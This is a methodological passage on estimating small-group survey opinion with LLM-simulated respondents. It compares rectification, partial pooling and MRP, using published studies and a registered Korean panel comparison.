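The correction removes the model's error only if the people surveyed belong to the group whose average the researcher wants. Suppose a model puts support at 50% among both men and women, but actual support is 60% among men and 40% among women. In a sample with equal numbers of each, the average error is zero, so a single correction for everyone leaves both groups' estimates 10 points off.

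Applying a single correction to every subgroup can make some estimates less accurate. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) used 100 respondents to correct a model's estimate of Americans' average daily calorie intake, then applied that correction to the subgroup estimates. The error fell from 13.9% to 8.7% for men but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. It fell for all five other reported subgroups, which were defined by race or income. The correction was probably too large for women because the model's error was much larger for men.

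For a group with no respondents, the researcher has to use a correction from other groups and assume that the model makes the same error in all of them. Surveying a few people from each group avoids this problem, but each group's correction is then noisy.

### How much rectification gains

The simple version of rectification can be noisier than ignoring the simulation altogether, because it adds the variation in simulated answers to the variation in human ones. The usual remedy is to multiply the simulated answers by a weight, *λ*:

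estimate = *λ* × average of all simulated answers + average of (human − *λ* × simulated) over the people surveyed

With *λ* = 0 this is the direct estimate, and with *λ* = 1 it is the simple version. It is unbiased for any *λ* chosen in advance. If the researcher can simulate an unlimited number of people, only the second average varies by chance:

variance = ( *σ*² − 2*λrσσ*ₘ + *λ*²*σ*ₘ² ) / *n*

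Here *n* is the number of people surveyed, *σ* and *σ*ₘ are the standard deviations of human and simulated answers in the group, and *r* is the correlation between a person's real answer and their simulated one. The variance is lowest when *λ* = *rσ*/*σ*ₘ, where it equals *σ*²(1 − *r*²)/*n*. The direct estimate has a variance of *σ*²/*n*, so *n* people are now worth:

*n* / (1 − *r*²)

| Correlation within the group | What 10 people are worth | Margin of error with 30 people |
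|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | ±18 points |
| 0.3 | 11 | ±17 points |
| 0.5 | 13 | ±15 points |
| 0.7 | 20 | ±13 points |
| 0.9 | 53 | ±8 points |

The gain is small unless the model predicts individuals well, which it usually doesn't. In Ahn and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1-mini explained 5.3% of the variation between people, which would make 10 people as informative as 10.6. Demographics alone may help even less. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* that a regression on demographics correctly predicted 47.0% of answers in a Taiwanese election survey, compared with 46.6% for always guessing the most common answer.

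The correlation also has to hold within the group. If the group is women over 65 and the personas give only age and sex, the prompts for its members are nearly identical. The simulated answers then don't predict how the women's real answers differ, so *r* is about zero.

Rectification therefore gains nothing from a model that is accurate only about the group as a whole. Suppose a model correctly predicts 40% support in a group but can't predict which members are in favour. With the best weight, the rectified estimate is just the human average. Partial pooling can still use the 40% as its prediction. In the earlier example with 10 respondents, partial pooling cut the standard deviation from about 16 points to 8.5, whereas rectification with a correlation of 0.3 would cut it only to about 15. Rectification does have the advantage of not pulling an unusual group's estimate towards a wrong prediction.

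More detailed personas can raise the correlation, but they limit how many people the researcher can simulate. If the personas use answers to earlier surveys, for example, the large simulated sample can include only people who took those surveys.

In very small groups, the researcher also can't estimate the best weight accurately. If both sets of answers are normally distributed and the researcher estimates *λ* from the same *n* people, the result of the formula above must be multiplied by (*n* − 3)/(*n* − 2). Ten people at a correlation of 0.3 are then worth 9.6 people, slightly fewer than without the simulation. To avoid this, the researcher can estimate *λ* from the survey's other respondents and use the group's own members only for the correction.

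### Where to spend a fixed number of human answers

Instead of correcting a model's answers afterwards, a researcher can fine-tune the model on human answers, meaning train it further so that it imitates them. Krsteski and colleagues compared the two approaches on the calorie survey and two questions from Pew's panel. One Pew question was about people's standard of living compared with their parents', and the other about whether Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions. They generated answers in four ways with small models such as Llama 3.1 8B, then rectified them using 100 human respondents. The errors below are averages over the three questions, as a percentage of the true value:

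| How the model produced its answers | Error before rectification | Error after | Gain in effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with demographics | 56% | 4.3% | 3–6% |
| Prompted with a persona based on earlier answers | 51% | 5.4% | 1–14% |
| Fine-tuned on earlier rounds of the survey | 35% | 2.8% | 1–3% |
| Fine-tuned on a large set of other Pew questions | 86% | 3.5% | 1–2% |

The large fall in error comes almost entirely from the 100 human answers. The average weight on the simulated answers was 0.15 for calories and 0.3 and 0.05 for the two Pew questions, so the rectified estimates were close to the plain human averages, which would also have had small errors. For example, if answers to the standard-of-living question have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, the average of 100 people's answers is typically off by 4%.

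The last column is a better measure of what the simulation added. At best, it made estimates from 100 people as precise as estimates from 114, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. When Krsteski and colleagues gave the simulated answers full weight, the estimates were less precise than the human average alone, and the effective sample size fell by about a third or more on average.

They also divided 1,000 human answers to the calorie survey between fine-tuning and rectification. The error was lowest when 200 went to fine-tuning and 800 to rectification. Using more answers for fine-tuning increased the measured gain in precision, but also the error and the uncertainty. They recommend reserving most of the human answers for rectification.

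The tested splits do not include the simplest option, averaging all 1,000 answers. For 800 rectified answers to give a better estimate than 1,000 plain ones, the correlation would have to exceed 0.45. The fine-tuned models' gains in the table imply a correlation below 0.2. Fine-tuning could still be worthwhile if one model serves many questions, or if the training answers come from surveys already paid for.

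### A pilot of 74 people

*Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a model could learn from a very small sample. In May 2020, 1,466 South Koreans had rated the accuracy of 36 claims about COVID-19, half of them false. The researchers drew a random pilot sample of 74 people and tried to predict the answers of the other 1,392 using prompting, rectification or fine-tuning.

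They scored each person's ability to tell true claims from false ones as their average rating of the true claims minus their average rating of the false ones. They then compared simulated and human scores in three ways. Structural fidelity measures whether traits such as age and scepticism relate to the simulated scores in the same way as to the human scores (1 is a perfect match). Marginal fidelity is the distance between the two distributions of scores (0 is a perfect match). Individual fidelity is the correlation between people's real and simulated scores.

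The best simulation overall was a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with an added component that chose between the answer options. These are its results by political group, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Group | People | Structural match | Distance between distributions | Individual correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,392 | 0.85 (0.76–0.89) | 0.17 (0.15–0.22) | 0.37 (0.33–0.42) |
| Conservatives | 215 | 0.40 (0.00–0.65) | 0.27 (0.22–0.37) | 0.17 (0.03–0.31) |
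| Independents | 812 | 0.86 (0.74–0.91) | 0.22 (0.18–0.25) | 0.29 (0.23–0.35) |
| Liberals | 365 | 0.73 (0.46–0.85) | 0.31 (0.24–0.39) | 0.22 (0.11–0.32) |

The individual correlation is lower in every political group than in the whole sample. Part of the overall correlation probably comes from the model knowing how the groups differ on average, which can't help correct an estimate for one group. By the formula above, a correlation of 0.37 makes 10 people equivalent to 11.6, while the conservatives' 0.17 makes them equivalent to only 10.3. The correlation for a single claim is probably lower still, because averaging over 36 claims removes much of the noise.

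The structural match for conservatives may be poor partly because the pilot probably included only about 11 of them, which gave the model little to learn from. The human correlations for 215 people are also noisy, which lowers the score of even a perfect simulation. Choi and colleagues call the differences between groups suggestive.

Rectification made the prompted simulations' average ratings of the false claims nearly identical. They ranged from 1.77 to 2.06 before and were all 2.11 or 2.12 afterwards. The true figure was 2.04, so rectification helped the worst simulation and made the other three slightly less accurate. The rectified figures are probably close to the pilot's own average, which was a little too high. But a researcher without the other 1,392 answers could not have known which simulations were already accurate.

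Rectification fails if the researcher measures the error on the same people they used for fine-tuning. A model that has memorised the pilot's answers will make no errors on them, so the correction will be zero even if the model is badly wrong about everyone else. One solution is to fine-tune on half of the pilot and measure the error on the other half, then swap the halves and average the two estimates.

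### Dividing respondents among questions

Simulated answers can also help to decide which questions need the most respondents. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, start from the variance that remains after rectification with the best weight, *A* = *σ*²(1 − *r*²), which they call the rectification difficulty. To minimise the total error for a given budget, the number of people who answer question *q* should be proportional to:

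√( *w*_q × *A*_q / *c*_q )

*w*_q is how much the researcher cares about the question, and *c*_q is the cost of each answer. A question with four times the difficulty should get twice as many respondents.

The researcher can't calculate *A* before collecting answers, so Ye and Yoganarasimhan trained a model to predict it from the wording of earlier questions. They tested the method on 68 questions about economic behaviour and 133 from a large American political survey. It reduced the mean squared error by 11.4% on the first set and 10.5% on the second, compared with asking every question equally often and using plain averages.

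Rectification alone contributed only 3.6% and 1.5%, and the rest of the benefit came from moving respondents between questions. The best weight on the simulated answers was zero for 66 of the 201 questions. With correlations this low, *A* is nearly the same as *σ*², so much of the benefit may have come from asking fewer people the questions on which nearly everyone agrees. A researcher could predict which questions those are from earlier surveys, without simulating any answers.

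The same rule can divide respondents among groups, although Ye and Yoganarasimhan focus on questions. If ten groups matter equally, cost the same to reach and have similar difficulty, each should get a tenth of the respondents, whatever its share of the population. In a survey of 1,500, a group that makes up 2% of the population would have 150 respondents instead of 30, and its margin of error would fall from 18 points to 8. Rectification would need a correlation of about 0.9 to reach the same margin of error with 30 respondents.

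### Confidence intervals without new respondents

A researcher who can't survey anyone on a new question can at least estimate how uncertain the simulated answer is. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, do this by limiting the number of simulated answers they use. With *k* simulated answers to a yes/no question, their 95% interval is:

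simulated average ± 1.96 × *s* × √( *C* / *k* )

*s* is the standard deviation of the simulated answers, and *C* is a number above 1 that widens the interval. If true support is 40% and the model's estimate is 60%, a large *k* gives a narrow interval around 60% that excludes the true value, while a small *k* gives a wide interval that probably includes it.

To choose *k*, the researcher takes similar questions that people have already answered and checks how often the simulated intervals contain the human averages. The researcher then picks the largest *k* for which at most 2.5% of the intervals miss the human average, both at that *k* and at every smaller one. The limit is half of the usual 5% because the human averages are themselves uncertain. The chosen *k* can be read as the number of real people whose answers would be about as informative as the model's. If it is 20, simulating thousands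 of answers gives the researcher about as much information as surveying 20 people.

Using this method for a small group would require that group's answers to the earlier questions. With 30 respondents per question, many human averages would fall outside the intervals by chance, so the method would make the model look less useful than it is. The method also needs at least 40 earlier questions before it allows a single miss, and YouGov's poll had only 15 questions of the kind described above. Even with enough questions, the 95% coverage is an average across them, so the intervals could be wrong much more often for questions about a chatbot's tone than for questions about what it should be allowed to do.

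### Learning from other questions and other groups

The remaining methods use existing surveys to learn how people answer, with the aim of needing fewer answers from a new group or to a new question. None of the tests below focused on AI behaviour.

*Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) fits regressions that move a model's predicted distribution of answers closer to the human one. It trains the regressions on some questions from three surveys and tests them on others. When five models were asked directly for a group's distribution, the regression raised the average match from 81 to 86 out of 100. The paper reports that as few as 1–10 human distributions can be enough for training.

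However, the match improved for some groups and worsened for others. The match was also 85 when the prompt didn't mention the group, so the regression seems mostly to have captured what survey answers look like in general. This does little to show how groups differ.

Kim and Lee (2023), in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, predict a person's missing answers from their other answers. Their model uses a language model's encoding of each question's text, and learns a set of 50 numbers for each respondent and another for each survey year. They trained it on the General Social Survey from 1972 to 2021 and tested it on answers they had hidden. It predicted answers well when the survey had asked the same question in other years, but only modestly well when the question was new.

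Kim and Lee's method could help with surveys that ask each person only some of the questions. YouGov asked 77 Black respondents its legal-advice question, and probably about 40 more answered other questions from the same set. The method could predict those 40 people's missing answers. Even perfect predictions would add no more information than asking those 40 people, and the method can't represent anyone who didn't take part in the survey.

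*Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) learns from groups instead of individuals. It adds a small network to a language model and trains that network on many groups' answers. Given a new group's answer distributions on 15 or 20 questions, the network predicts the group's answers to other questions. Zhao and colleagues trained it on some of 22 American demographic groups and tested it on the rest, then did the same with 14 countries. Its predictions matched the new groups' answers better than the next best method's did, by 7.1% for the American groups and 8.4% for the countries.

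This test is easier than a real application for two reasons. All groups answered the same questions, so the network had probably learned how other groups answered the ones it was tested on. A fair benchmark would be those groups' average answer, but Zhao and colleagues did not include it among the seven methods they compared with the network. The demographic groups also overlap, since the same person can count as a woman, a Democrat and a graduate. In a real application with 30 respondents, each of the 15 or 20 distributions would have errors of around 9 points, which could weaken the predictions considerably.

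SubPOP, a dataset by Suh and colleagues (2025), contains the answers of 22 American subpopulations to 3,229 Pew questions. A model fine-tuned on it needs only a description of a new group to predict that group's answers. Krsteski and colleagues tested the fine-tuned model because earlier work had found that it generalised to new surveys and subpopulations, but it had the largest average error in their test before rectification. Most of that error came from the calorie question, which is very unlike an opinion poll. On the two Pew questions, the model did about as well as prompting with demographics. Its errors were 45% and 33%, compared with 48% and 31% for prompting.

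Huang, Li and Shao (2025) observe in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* that fine-tuning of this kind mostly reproduces the training data, including its sampling error. Their method adds a second stage that compares pairs of cells that differ in one characteristic, such as urban and rural people who are otherwise alike, and averages the difference over many pairs. It then trains the model to apply that average difference when predicting the smaller cell in each pair.

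They tested this on 20 questions from each of five large social surveys, training on 1,000 to 4,000 respondents and treating the full survey as the truth. With a small Qwen model, the average distance from the true distributions was 0.135 for the training data, 0.121 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.106 with the second stage. The final estimates were closer to the truth than the training data in at least 94% of cells, compared with 48–63% for ordinary fine-tuning. The method also did well for rare cells and for some that were missing from the training data.

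Huang, Li and Shao say that this reduces the number of respondents needed by 53–69%. The saving appears smaller, about 38%, when calculated from the distances. This assumes that the distances are inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so that going from 0.135 to 0.106 is equivalent to having 1.6 times as many respondents.

The second stage also resembles a multilevel model without interactions, since both assume that living in a city changes everyone's answer by a similar amount. Huang, Li and Shao did not compare their method with such a model, so the improvement may come from pooling information across cells rather than from the language model's simulated answers.

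| Method | What it needs for a new group |
|---|---|
| Kim and Lee | Members' answers to other questions in the same survey |
| Group Preference Optimization | The group's answer distributions on 15–20 other questions |
| SubPOP | A description of the group |
| Distribution shift alignment | A description of the group, and 1,000 or more people's answers to the same question |

PRISM and the survey by Zhang and colleagues are just large enough to supply the 1,000 answers that distribution shift alignment needs. But Huang, Li and Shao say the method works best when data are limited but not extremely scarce. Its second stage uses only pairs of cells with at least 10 respondents each, and a survey of 1,000 people divided by five or six characteristics would have few cells that large.

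## A direct comparison of partial pooling and simulated respondents

The value of simulated respondents depends on how well a researcher could do without them. Howard Kim compared ten estimators on the same small samples from the Korea Media Panel Survey, which asks the same households every year what media they use. The questions cover whether people use services such as YouTube, messaging apps and AI tools, not how they want AI to behave.

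The 2024 survey includes 8,675 people aged 10 or over. Kim divided them into 14 cells by sex and seven age bands and treated the survey's weighted average in each cell as the truth. He then drew 200 samples each of 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 people. A sample of 100 averages about seven people per cell.

He ran three tests of the estimators. In the first, the sample included every cell. In the second, he removed one cell and used the estimators to predict its average from the other 13. In the third, he applied them to a sample from 2024 and compared the estimates with the 2025 survey, which he treated as the truth. Unless stated otherwise, the errors below are averages over six yes/no questions. These exclude the survey's questions about AI services and short videos, because some estimators use the 2023 survey, which didn't include them.

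The simulated answers come from *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, which Kim wrote with Keuntae Cho. They had Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and LG's EXAONE each answer as about 8,000 fictional Koreans. Each persona had a sex, age, education, job, province, life story, hobbies and tastes in media. With Gemini, 8,000 respondents cost about $25.

Without correction, these answers were a poor guide to differences between groups. Over all eight questions, the average error for a cell was 18.3 points for Gemini and 15.1 for EXAONE, compared with 11.6 when every cell was assumed to match the national average. Gemini exaggerated the gap between young and old. It overestimated the use of AI by 47 points among people in their 20s but by only 2 points among people aged 70 and over, and it underestimated video streaming by 64 points among people in their 60s.

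### What counted as a win

To compare two estimators, Kim subtracted one's average error from the other's in each of the 200 draws. An estimator counted as better only if the middle 95% of these differences all favoured it, so it had to have the lower average error in at least 97.5% of the draws. The difference counted as meaningful only if it also averaged at least one point.

This rule is strict. An estimator that does better in 90% of samples is better on average, but the comparison has no winner under this rule, because a researcher with a single sample would still have a one in ten chance of doing worse with that estimator.

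Kim registered the rule, the estimators and seven predictions before he ran the comparison, and made the registration public once the analyses were complete. He had already analysed the same survey and run a pilot with samples of 100, so his predictions weren't blind, but only one of the seven held in full.

### Groups with some respondents

When the sample could include people from every cell, the average errors in percentage points were:

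| Estimator | 50 people | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimates | 13.04 | 10.89 | 8.67 | 6.54 | 4.71 |
| MRP | 8.76 | 6.48 | 4.93 | 3.79 | 3.02 |
| EXAONE's answers, corrected using the sample | 8.66 | 7.98 | 7.41 | 6.97 | 6.76 |
| Last year's full survey | 3.67 | 3.67 | 3.67 | 3.67 | 3.67 |

To express MRP's advantage in respondents, Kim fitted a curve to the errors of the direct estimates:

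average error = 57.7 × *n*^(−0.367)

By this curve, direct estimates need about 384 respondents to match the 6.48 points that MRP achieved with 100. At the other sample sizes, MRP matched direct estimates from 3.4 to 4.1 times as many respondents. Kim had predicted that direct estimates would catch up between 200 and 400 respondents, but they were still 1.69 points behind at 800.

With 50 respondents, the corrected simulation was as accurate as MRP, but it improved little with more respondents, and from 400 it was less accurate than the direct estimates. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* reports a similar pattern with a more flexible correction and all eight questions. Corrected simulation's largest lead over an estimator that partially pools only real answers was 2.3 points, with about 80 respondents. The lead was gone by 430 respondents for Gemini and 860 for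 EXAONE.

Last year's survey did better than MRP at every sample size except the largest, but it had 9,699 respondents. When Kim used equally small samples from it, MRP did better at every size. Last year's survey also had the advantage of covering mostly the same households, and the six questions exclude the fastest-changing behaviour, generative AI use. The share of people using generative AI rose from 13.7% in 2024 to 31.6% in 2025, so an old survey would have given a poor estimate of it. An earlier survey about AI behaviour would help only if it used the same questions and people's views had changed little since.

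### Three ways to use simulated answers for an unobserved group

**As a fixed prior for each cell.** The researcher starts from the simulated rate in each cell and lets real answers revise it. Kim did this with a beta-binomial model. Before it takes any real answers into account, the model assumes that the true rate in cell *j* comes from a beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1, with its mean at the simulated rate *sⱼ*:

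*pⱼ* ~ Beta( *κsⱼ*, *κ*(1 − *sⱼ*) )

*κ* is the number of real respondents that the simulated rate is worth. If *yⱼ* of the cell's *nⱼ* respondents say yes, then:

estimate = ( *yⱼ* + *κsⱼ* ) / ( *nⱼ* + *κ* )

This is the pooling formula from earlier with the simulated rate as the prediction. Suppose the simulated rate is 60% and *κ* is 20. If 3 of 10 respondents say yes, the estimate is (3 + 12)/30, or 50%. If the cell has no respondents, the estimate is 12/20, or 60%. Respondents in other cells can change *κ*, but *κ* cancels out when *nⱼ* is zero.

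For removed cells, this method returned the raw simulation. With EXAONE's answers, the error was 14.42 points with 50 respondents and 14.43 with 800. Using the sample's overall average for the removed cell gave lower errors of 13.70 and 12.09 points, respectively.

A prior can avoid this problem if it applies to something the cells share, such as how much an answer changes with age, because answers from other cells can then be used to revise it. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) uses language models to set priors of this kind, though not for survey data. On one partly artificial dataset, the prior from Claude Opus 4.7 reduced the error by 3.2% with 20 observations, but no language model's prior helped with 35 or more.

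**As an estimate with its bias removed.** Kim calculated the gap between simulated and real rates in every observed cell, fitted a straight line to the gaps by age, and subtracted the line from the simulated rates:

estimate = *sⱼ* − ( *b*₀ + *b*₁ × age band of *j* )

This resembles rectification, except that the correction for a removed cell comes from other cells. If the simulated rate is 20 points too high for people in their 20s and correct for people in their 60s, the error estimated from the line is 10 points for people in their 40s.

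With 50 respondents, the correction cut EXAONE's error for removed cells to 9.52 points. With 800, the error was still 7.88 points, probably because the errors don't follow a straight line. In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, the best-fitting correction was usually a curve. With about 2,600 respondents and all eight questions, choosing the correction's shape from the data reduced EXAONE's error for removed cells from 7.7 to 5.7 points.

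Correction can also increase error, because the researcher estimates the bias from a small sample. When Kim corrected last year's survey in the same way, its error for removed cells rose from 3.67 to 5.60 points with 100 respondents and fell, to 3.27, only with 800. Last year's survey had little bias to remove, so the noise in the bias estimate mattered more.

**As a predictor inside the multilevel model.** Kim added the simulated rate to MRP:

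log-odds of *pⱼ* = *α* + *β* × sex of *j* + *u*[age of *j*] + *γ* × ( *zⱼ* − *z̄* )

*zⱼ* is the simulated rate on the log-odds scale, and *z̄* is its average over all cells. The model estimates *γ* from the observed cells. If the simulated answers exaggerate every difference by a factor of two, the best *γ* is about 0.5. If they are too high by the same amount in every cell, subtracting *z̄* removes the error. If they are unrelated to the real answers, *γ* should be close to zero, which leaves ordinary MRP.

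Simulated answers can therefore help even if they are consistently too high or too low, as long as they are correlated with the true answers. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) applies the same idea to population averages, using rectification on 83 questions from two large American surveys. Models trained on survey data added as much precision as 7–12% more respondents would have, and language models added less.

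These are the average errors for removed cells in Kim's study, in percentage points:

| Estimator | 50 people | 200 | 800 | Registered in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average of the sample | 13.7 | 12.5 | 12.1 | Yes |
| EXAONE as a fixed prior | 14.4 | 14.4 | 14.4 | Yes |
| EXAONE with its bias removed | 9.5 | 8.4 | 7.9 | Yes |
| MRP | 11.1 | 6.9 | 4.6 | Yes |
| Strengthened MRP | 9.9 | 6.1 | 4.2 | No |
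| MRP with EXAONE as a predictor | 10.3 | 6.6 | 4.5 | No |
| MRP with Gemini as a predictor | 8.3 | 5.4 | 3.7 | No |
| Last year's full survey | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 | Yes |

With 50 respondents, adding Gemini's answers reduced MRP's error from 11.09 to 8.33 points. The strengthened version of MRP, which pulls each age band towards its neighbours and lets the effect of age differ by sex, cut the error to 9.86 without simulated answers. So a better model alone gave nearly half of the improvement. Kim does not report a version that combines the better structure with the simulated answers, which might do better still.

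EXAONE's answers helped less than the better structure did. A researcher could easily have chosen EXAONE, because its estimates were more accurate than Gemini's after bias removal and only slightly less accurate before it. Kim attributes Gemini's success as a predictor to its pattern of differences between cells, which the statistical model can rescale. Gemini's main fault was exaggerating the effect of age, which a single coefficient can partly correct.

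### Planned and unplanned comparisons

The central registered prediction was that simulated answers would beat pooling for unobserved groups. The test compared the fixed prior and the bias correction, each with two language models, against two baselines at five sample sizes, for a total of 40 comparisons. Simulation won 10, the baselines won 22, and 8 had no winner.

All ten wins were against the weaker baseline, a beta-binomial model that uses no simulated answers and pulls every cell towards one overall average. It doesn't use age or sex, so it can't extrapolate to a missing cell. Simulation had no wins against MRP. It came closest with 50 respondents, when EXAONE's corrected answers were 1.56 points more accurate than MRP on average and more accurate in 92.5% of draws, but this didn't count as a win under the registered rule.

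Kim built the predictor version and the strengthened MRP after seeing these results. As one precaution, he used artificial data to decide how far the model could rely on the simulated answers before he tried it on the real survey. But he tested the idea on the same draws that had suggested it, so it still needs a test on new data.

### A group that the personas leave out

The collection of personas contains nobody under 19, so the simulated cell for ages 10 to 19 consists entirely of 19-year-olds, who make up only 15.5% of the real respondents in that cell. EXAONE's estimate was 11.84 points from the average of the whole cell but 7.45 points from the average of the survey's 75 real 19-year-olds.

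When Kim left out both teenage cells, the corrected simulation beat MRP by 2.50 points with 50 respondents, which counted as a win under his rule. It led the strengthened MRP by only 1.03 points, which did not count as a win.

Reweighting the personas can't make up for groups missing from the persona collection. A researcher who wants to simulate the views of recent immigrants or people who rarely go online should first check that the collection includes them.

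### Intervals and worst errors

Across all eight questions, MRP's 95% intervals contained the true value 86% of the time with 50 respondents and 82% with 800. Coverage can fall as the sample grows because the intervals narrow but the model's bias remains.

Weighting may be one source of bias. Kim fitted MRP to unweighted answers but scored it against weighted averages, and the weighted and unweighted averages differ by about 2 points in a typical cell. He does not claim to have found the cause of the low coverage.

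The intervals were least reliable when nearly everyone or hardly anyone used a service. With 100 respondents, coverage was 68% for the quarter of cells closest to 0% or 100%. Questions about AI behaviour on which nearly everyone agrees could have the same problem. Coverage was also poor across years, falling from 69% with 50 respondents to 52% with 800, because a larger sample from 2024 contains no information about what changed by 2025.

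The choice of language model affected the intervals much more than the estimates. For removed cells, the fixed prior's intervals contained the true value only 53–56% of the time with Gemini's answers. When every cell was in the sample, they contained it 62–79% of the time with Gemini's answers and 85–91% with EXAONE's.

Intervals that are too narrow can still show which estimates are least certain. In *Simulating area-level population outcomes*, Beecham and Clark (2026) checked MRP's estimates against known values and found that its uncertainty ranges began to widen where its errors were larger.

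Even with every cell in the sample, MRP's worst cell was off by 38.9 points with 50 respondents and by 19.5 with 800.

For removed cells, EXAONE as a fixed prior had the highest average error of Kim's 12 variants, but in samples of 50 and 100 it had the third-lowest worst error. Its worst cell was off by 42.4 points, compared with 49.5 for MRP. I would not rely on these figures to choose it, even if the priority were to avoid badly misjudging any group. A strange sample can't affect the fixed prior, so its worst error is the largest error in the simulated answers, and another simulation could contain a larger one.

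### How far the results carry over

Nobody appears to have replicated the study, which has one author and uses data from one country. Kim reran the whole analysis with new random draws, and the conclusion changed in only 2 of 118 comparisons. This shows that the particular draws mattered little, but the rerun used the same survey and simulated answers.

The closest work by others is a study by Andrew Gordon and colleagues at Prolific, which sells access to human participants. According to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*, simulating 996 individuals gave about three times the error of asking a model once without any persona. Asking each persona for probabilities instead of a single answer cut the error by 35–48%. Applying MRP to the simulated answers did not reduce the remaining error. The study's main results are for national figures,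 so it doesn't test estimates for small groups.

*PoSSUM* (2025), a method for polling social-media users with language models, also applies MRP to data that the language models generate, partly to smooth out stereotyped differences between groups. Smoothing can reduce an exaggerated difference, but a model fitted only to simulated answers can't be used to identify which differences are exaggerated. Kim's predictor version makes this possible because it estimates *γ* from real answers.

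Kim's test made estimation easier than it would be in a typical survey about AI behaviour. He drew his samples at random from the survey he treated as the truth, so they had no selection bias. The groups of interest were the cells themselves, so he could skip the averaging step of MRP. A researcher who adds education, religion or chatbot use to the model has to average over many cells, and Marbach points out that the population counts this requires are often unavailable.

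Removing one cell at a time is also an easy test. When women in their 60s are missing, the model can still use data from men in their 60s. If a survey reached nobody in their 60s, MRP would have much less information about that age group. Simulated answers might then be more useful, but the model would also have fewer observed cells to check them against.

The biggest uncertainty is whether these results about service use apply to preferences about AI behaviour. Age strongly predicts whether Koreans use many of these services, which helps a model built on age and sex. If demographic groups barely differ in how they want a chatbot to behave, pooling will still give accurate averages, but a simulation that exaggerates group differences will add little real information. If groups differ for reasons unrelated to age and sex, this study provides no evidence that either method can find those differences.

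The simulated answers may also describe the wrong year. In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, both models overestimated the use of generative AI in 2024 by more than 20 points but came within 8 points of the 2025 figure. Opinions about AI could change as quickly as its use did.

### The same test with questions about AI behaviour

An equivalent test needs a large survey of what people want from AI. If it randomly recruited 8,000 adults in one country and divided them into 14 groups by age and sex, each group would have about 570 people and a margin of error of about 4 points. The survey should ask everyone the same 20 or 30 questions, covering both what chatbots should be allowed to do and how they should talk, since simulation may work for one and not the other. It should also record traits such as party, religion and chatbot use.

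Researchers could then draw samples of 50 to 800 people, as Kim did, and compare direct estimates, a multilevel model that uses the order of the age bands, and the same model with simulated answers as a predictor. The main registered comparison should be between the two models, for unobserved groups. The test should remove single cells, whole age bands, and groups defined by other traits, such as members of one religion.

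The comparison should include a simpler predictor than the simulated answers, such as the share of people in each cell who use chatbots daily. If that predictor reduces the error as much as the simulated answers do, the simulation is unnecessary. The researchers should also generate the simulated answers before publishing any results from the survey, so that the language models can't have learned the results in training.
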